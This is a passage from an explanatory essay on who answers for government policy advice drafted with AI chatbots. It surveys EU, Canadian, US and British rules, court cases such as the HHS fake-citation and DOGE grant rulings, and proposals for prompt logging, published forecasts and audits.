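1 − 0.7³ = 66%

which is slightly worse than one careful person, at three times the cost.

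This is a good argument against giving several people the same task, but not against giving them different ones. Each person's responsibility also doesn't necessarily shrink as more people become involved. If two people carelessly approve an unsafe bridge, each has still approved an unsafe bridge. Someone still has to answer for the whole, because otherwise nobody is responsible for a fault that falls between two jobs. In a parliamentary system that person is normally the minister, who must explain everything but deserves blame for only some of it.

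Such a division might have helped in the Robodebt case. Many officials knew some of the facts, and several could say that the legal question was someone else's job. If one named person had been required to certify to cabinet that the scheme was lawful, with the lawyers' advice attached, that person would have had to show ministers the problem, refuse to sign or lie.

A poor division of responsibility could also create a moral crumple zone on purpose. A department might make a junior analyst responsible for checking an AI-written briefing, then allow half an hour for the job. Before assigning the check, the department should make sure the analyst has enough time, access to the sources and the authority to stop the briefing from going to the minister. If it doesn't, the manager who set the deadline should answer for whatever the analyst missed.

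## What do laws and government rules require today?

Suppose a finance minister asks a chatbot whether to tax sugary drinks. It recommends a tax of 20 cents a litre, and the minister puts that in the next budget. Most current AI rules would not apply to this advice, although the tax could affect everyone in the country. If the same government used a program to help decide who gets a benefit, it might have to test the program, document it and supervise its use.

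| Rule | What it applies to | Does it cover advice on the drinks tax? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Listed uses, such as hiring, benefits and border control | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions about a person | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | No, but departments can comply voluntarily |
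| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on certain interests | Probably not |

The reason for the difference is that someone who loses a benefit because of a program's mistake may have no other way to challenge it, whereas a parliament can amend or reject a tax. But members of parliament can't question a chatbot's role in a tax unless they know a chatbot was involved.

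### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" uses. For public bodies, these uses include assessing who qualifies for benefits and certain work in policing, education, border control and the courts. General policy advice is not on the list. The closest entry covers systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, which does not include briefing a minister.

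The requirements would suit policy advice quite well. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits and override it, and it mentions automation bias in systems that make recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess whose rights a system could harm before they first use it.

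None of these three articles applies yet, even to the listed uses. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

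The Act's labelling rules come closer to covering the drinks tax example. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry that checks its documents before publishing them would therefore not need a label. Companies must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. For systems already on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Software might then detect that a chatbot drafted a briefing, but not that an official read the chatbot's answer and wrote the briefing by hand.

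Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a recommendation that officials nearly always follow could count as a decision. But Article 22 would still apply only to decisions about particular people, such as whether someone has underpaid a tax, and not to setting the tax rate for everyone.

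### Canada and the United States

Canada separates administrative decisions from policy more explicitly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is meant to reduce the risks that automated decisions pose to the public. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers, for example, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer deciding on a permit, even if the officer makes the final decision. It does not cover research, brainstorming or drafting that doesn't affect anyone's legal rights or interests.

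The guide suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily with the directive when a system supports policy decisions. A finance department could assess the risks of its chatbot and publish the results, as the directive requires for administrative decisions. The requirement to offer people recourse is harder to adapt, because whether to have a drinks tax is not decided separately for each person.

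The American definition is broader. In April 2025, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on interests such as civil rights, access to housing or jobs, and human health and safety. The definition is not limited to decisions about one person, and a use can be high-impact even if a human reviews it. The safeguards could plausibly apply if an agency relaxed an air pollution limit mainly because a model recommended it.

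They would require the agency to test the system and assess its impact. Someone who had not helped develop the system would review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk would have to sign it. But the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits, not tax or general policy advice. An agency could also describe a chatbot as one source among many instead of a principal basis. As of 24 June 2026, a White House list of memoranda included no replacement for this one.

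*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), another American memorandum, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires contracts for language models to include standards of accuracy and neutrality. It would apply to the tax advice if an official got it from a model bought under such a contract. One standard is that models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, according to Government Executive (2025). Agencies must also let staff report answers that break the rules. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It could make chatbots less overconfident, but it would not stop an official from deleting a chatbot's caveats before passing on its advice.

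### Guidance for officials

Guidance for civil servants applies to policy work more often than laws do, but it is usually vague. Britain's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate AI output. Marsh objects that this assumes reviewers can tell what the AI contributed. That may be impossible once several people have edited a paper. Germany's federal guidelines ask for traceable results but let each authority decide which steps it can give to AI without losing traceability.

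Britain also publishes transparency records for algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. Each record describes the tool, as Redbox's did, but not its individual answers. A record could show that the finance ministry had a chatbot, but not that the chatbot had suggested the drinks tax.

The Swiss government's Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence has a more demanding standard. Officials must be able to justify, at any time, decisions they base on AI output. For the drinks tax, an official would have to explain why the rate should be 20 cents and not 10, and could not just say that a chatbot recommended it. Marsh finds the standard promising but wants more detail about how officials should meet it. It would also be more useful if officials had to write down their reasons before deciding, because afterwards a chatbot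 could supply them.

### Older duties that still apply

Courts required governments to give reasons and use their own judgement long before officials had chatbots. In the United States, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it doubted that the seat belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that relied on a chatbot's list of options could make the same mistake if the list left out an obvious one.

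A federal court applied this standard in August 2026 to a policy based partly on studies that may not exist. Congress had provided $101 million to reduce teenage pregnancy and reserved most of it for copying programmes that had already worked. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then wrote new grant conditions that favoured abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined approach to teaching about fertility and how the body works. In *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" and blocked it while the case continues. The ruling did not restore grants that HHS had already cancelled.

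Two of the seven articles HHS cited appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). In a passage Public Citizen quoted, Cooper called such references "a hallmark" of AI-generated citations, but this does not prove that HHS used AI. The policy had other problems that genuine references would not have fixed. HHS acknowledged in the grant notices that there was almost no evidence for body literacy, and it had not rebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence generally doesn't work.

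In another case, the government tried to blame the chatbot. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT when they cancelled humanities grants in April 2025. They gave it short project descriptions and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to CBS News, they acknowledged not examining any of the applications. They cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

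The government argued that if anyone had discriminated against particular viewpoints, it was ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and decided what to look for. The judge ruled the grant cancellations unlawful because they violated free speech and DOGE had no authority to make them, not because they were arbitrary. The case concerned individual grants, but it is hard to see why blaming a chatbot would work any better as a defense of a general policy.

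English law also has a rule against surrendering discretion: an official with the power to decide something can't hand that decision to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

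A minister can consult a chatbot under this rule, but a policy of approving whatever it recommended would probably be unlawful. Such a policy would be hard to prove, because a minister who read each recommendation for a minute before signing could claim to have considered it.

These older duties are stronger safeguards for regulations than for taxes. American courts apply the arbitrariness standard to agencies, but not to the president or to Congress, which sets federal taxes. English courts can quash a minister's regulations but can't strike down an Act of Parliament. If Parliament passed the drinks tax, nobody could get it overturned in court by showing that the minister had followed a chatbot's advice without question.

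### Getting hold of the prompts

Journalists and researchers have used freedom of information laws, which let people request documents from public bodies, to try to find out what ministers ask chatbots. In the best-known success, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Marsh describes seven fairly simple questions, including which podcasts Kyle should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last question relates to policy, but the list doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answer affected anything Kyle did.

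The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", so the public has seen only a very small sample. In British law, this term can include requests that would take a disproportionate amount of work, so the refusals do not necessarily mean that the government had something embarrassing to hide.

AlgorithmWatch sent similar requests in Germany. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister so far. Yet Wildberger had told *Die Zeit* that he regularly had long sessions with them, particularly Claude. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry regards this use as private, but Marsh finds it hard to see how a digital minister's use of chatbots to structure his thoughts could be separate from his job. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellery's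 reply was overdue when Marsh wrote in April 2026.

American records law could leave a similar gap. Whether a prompt is an official record depends on how the agency uses it, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (reported in August by Graham, 2026, in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Prompts that staff save in an agency system and circulate are likely to count, but rough notes that one person keeps for convenience, and that play no part in a decision, do not count. A conversation that remains only on ChatGPT's servers has not necessarily entered the agency's records.

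An official could therefore spend an hour discussing a drinks tax with a chatbot, form a view, and leave the agency with nothing to disclose. The guidance treats reliance in decision-making as a reason to keep material, but somebody first has to recognise that the conversation influenced the decision. Even when material counts as a record, agencies can delete certain intermediate records once they have produced the next version.

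### Should departments keep every prompt?

One way to close this gap is to require departments to log their staff's prompts and the AI's answers. In the humanities case, the Miami Herald reports, the judge criticised DOGE's prompts as ill-defined and lacking context. The judge could do so because the court knew what DOGE had asked. Logs would also let a department check whether its officials were all getting the same advice.

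Storing officials' exchanges with AI systems would be cheap. If 5,000 officials each had 20 exchanges a day for 220 working days, they would produce 22 million exchanges a year. At 5 kilobytes each, these would take up 110 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Disclosing them would cost more because an official would have to check each prompt for confidential information. At a minute per prompt, a request for 3,000 prompts would take 50 hours to check.

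The main objection to publishing prompts is that officials need to explore bad ideas in private. An official who expects to see every prompt in a newspaper may avoid asking useful questions, or ask them on a personal phone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep all the logs for auditors, courts and inquiries, but routinely publish only the prompts that contributed directly to an adopted recommendation. The logs would still miss chatbot conversations on personal phones, so departments would also need to ban such conversations for official work and provide a chatbot good enough that staff had little reason to use another.

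### Publishing a forecast with the policy

A government could also publish a forecast whenever it adopts an AI system's recommendation. For the drinks tax, it might predict that purchases of sugary drinks will fall by 10% within two years, with an 80% chance that the fall will be between 6% and 14%. This would make the government state what the tax is for and how sure it is of the effect.

The work probably takes an analyst a few days for each policy, and less where a government already publishes estimates. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, publishes forecasts of how much tax changes will raise and ratings of how uncertain those forecasts are.

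Ministers will object that opponents could use any wrong forecast against them. They could protect themselves by publishing very wide ranges, which would make the forecasts useless. Statisticians have a scoring method that discourages this. For an 80% range, it is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

and a lower score is better. If purchases fell by only 4%, the forecast of 6% to 14% would score 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. A range of 0% to 40% would contain the result but score 40. A ministry would therefore do better with an honest forecast that was slightly wrong than with one too vague to fail.

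### Checking what happened

A published forecast is of little use unless someone compares it with the results. The review should also estimate how much of any change the policy caused, since purchases of sugary drinks might have fallen without the tax. This could take a few days if sales data already exist and there is a good comparison, or it could require a large study for something like a school reform. A government that wants a comparison group usually has to plan one before the policy starts.

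Critics often object that reviews arrive too late to matter. By then, the minister may have changed jobs and the department may have replaced its AI system. Reviews are also easy to postpone. Britain has required reviews of many business regulations, normally within five years, but departments have often missed the deadline.

One wrong forecast also shows very little about the system that made it, because even well-judged 80% ranges miss one result in five. Reviewing many forecasts together is more informative. Suppose a ministry reviews 20 unrelated forecasts and only 12 of the results fall within their ranges. If each range had an 80% chance of being right, a result this bad or worse would happen only about 3% of the time, so the ministry should suspect that its forecasts are overconfident. Ministries therefore have good reason to review many small policies cheaply instead of studying only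 the most controversial ones. They should choose some of the policies at random, or they may review only those they expect to look good.

### Bringing in an auditor

An independent auditor could check whether the studies cited in a briefing exist and support its claims, and whether the chatbot's assessment changes when someone changes the minister's name. Vought's memorandum requires an independent review of high-impact AI, but the reviewer works for the same agency. An auditor who reports to parliament would have less reason to protect the department.

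Auditing every AI-assisted briefing would be expensive, but auditing a sample need not be. Checking 50 briefings a year at two days each would take 100 days, a little under half of one auditor's working year. Testing the AI system itself would cost more, and the department would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed models, possibly several times a year.

The main objection is that an auditor can't tell whether a policy is wise. A clean audit of the drinks tax briefing would show only that its references were genuine, but a minister might present it as approval of the tax. Britain's National Audit Office is legally barred from questioning the merits of policy objectives. That restriction could help here, because an auditor could report that a briefing had left out the strongest study against the tax without taking a side on the tax.
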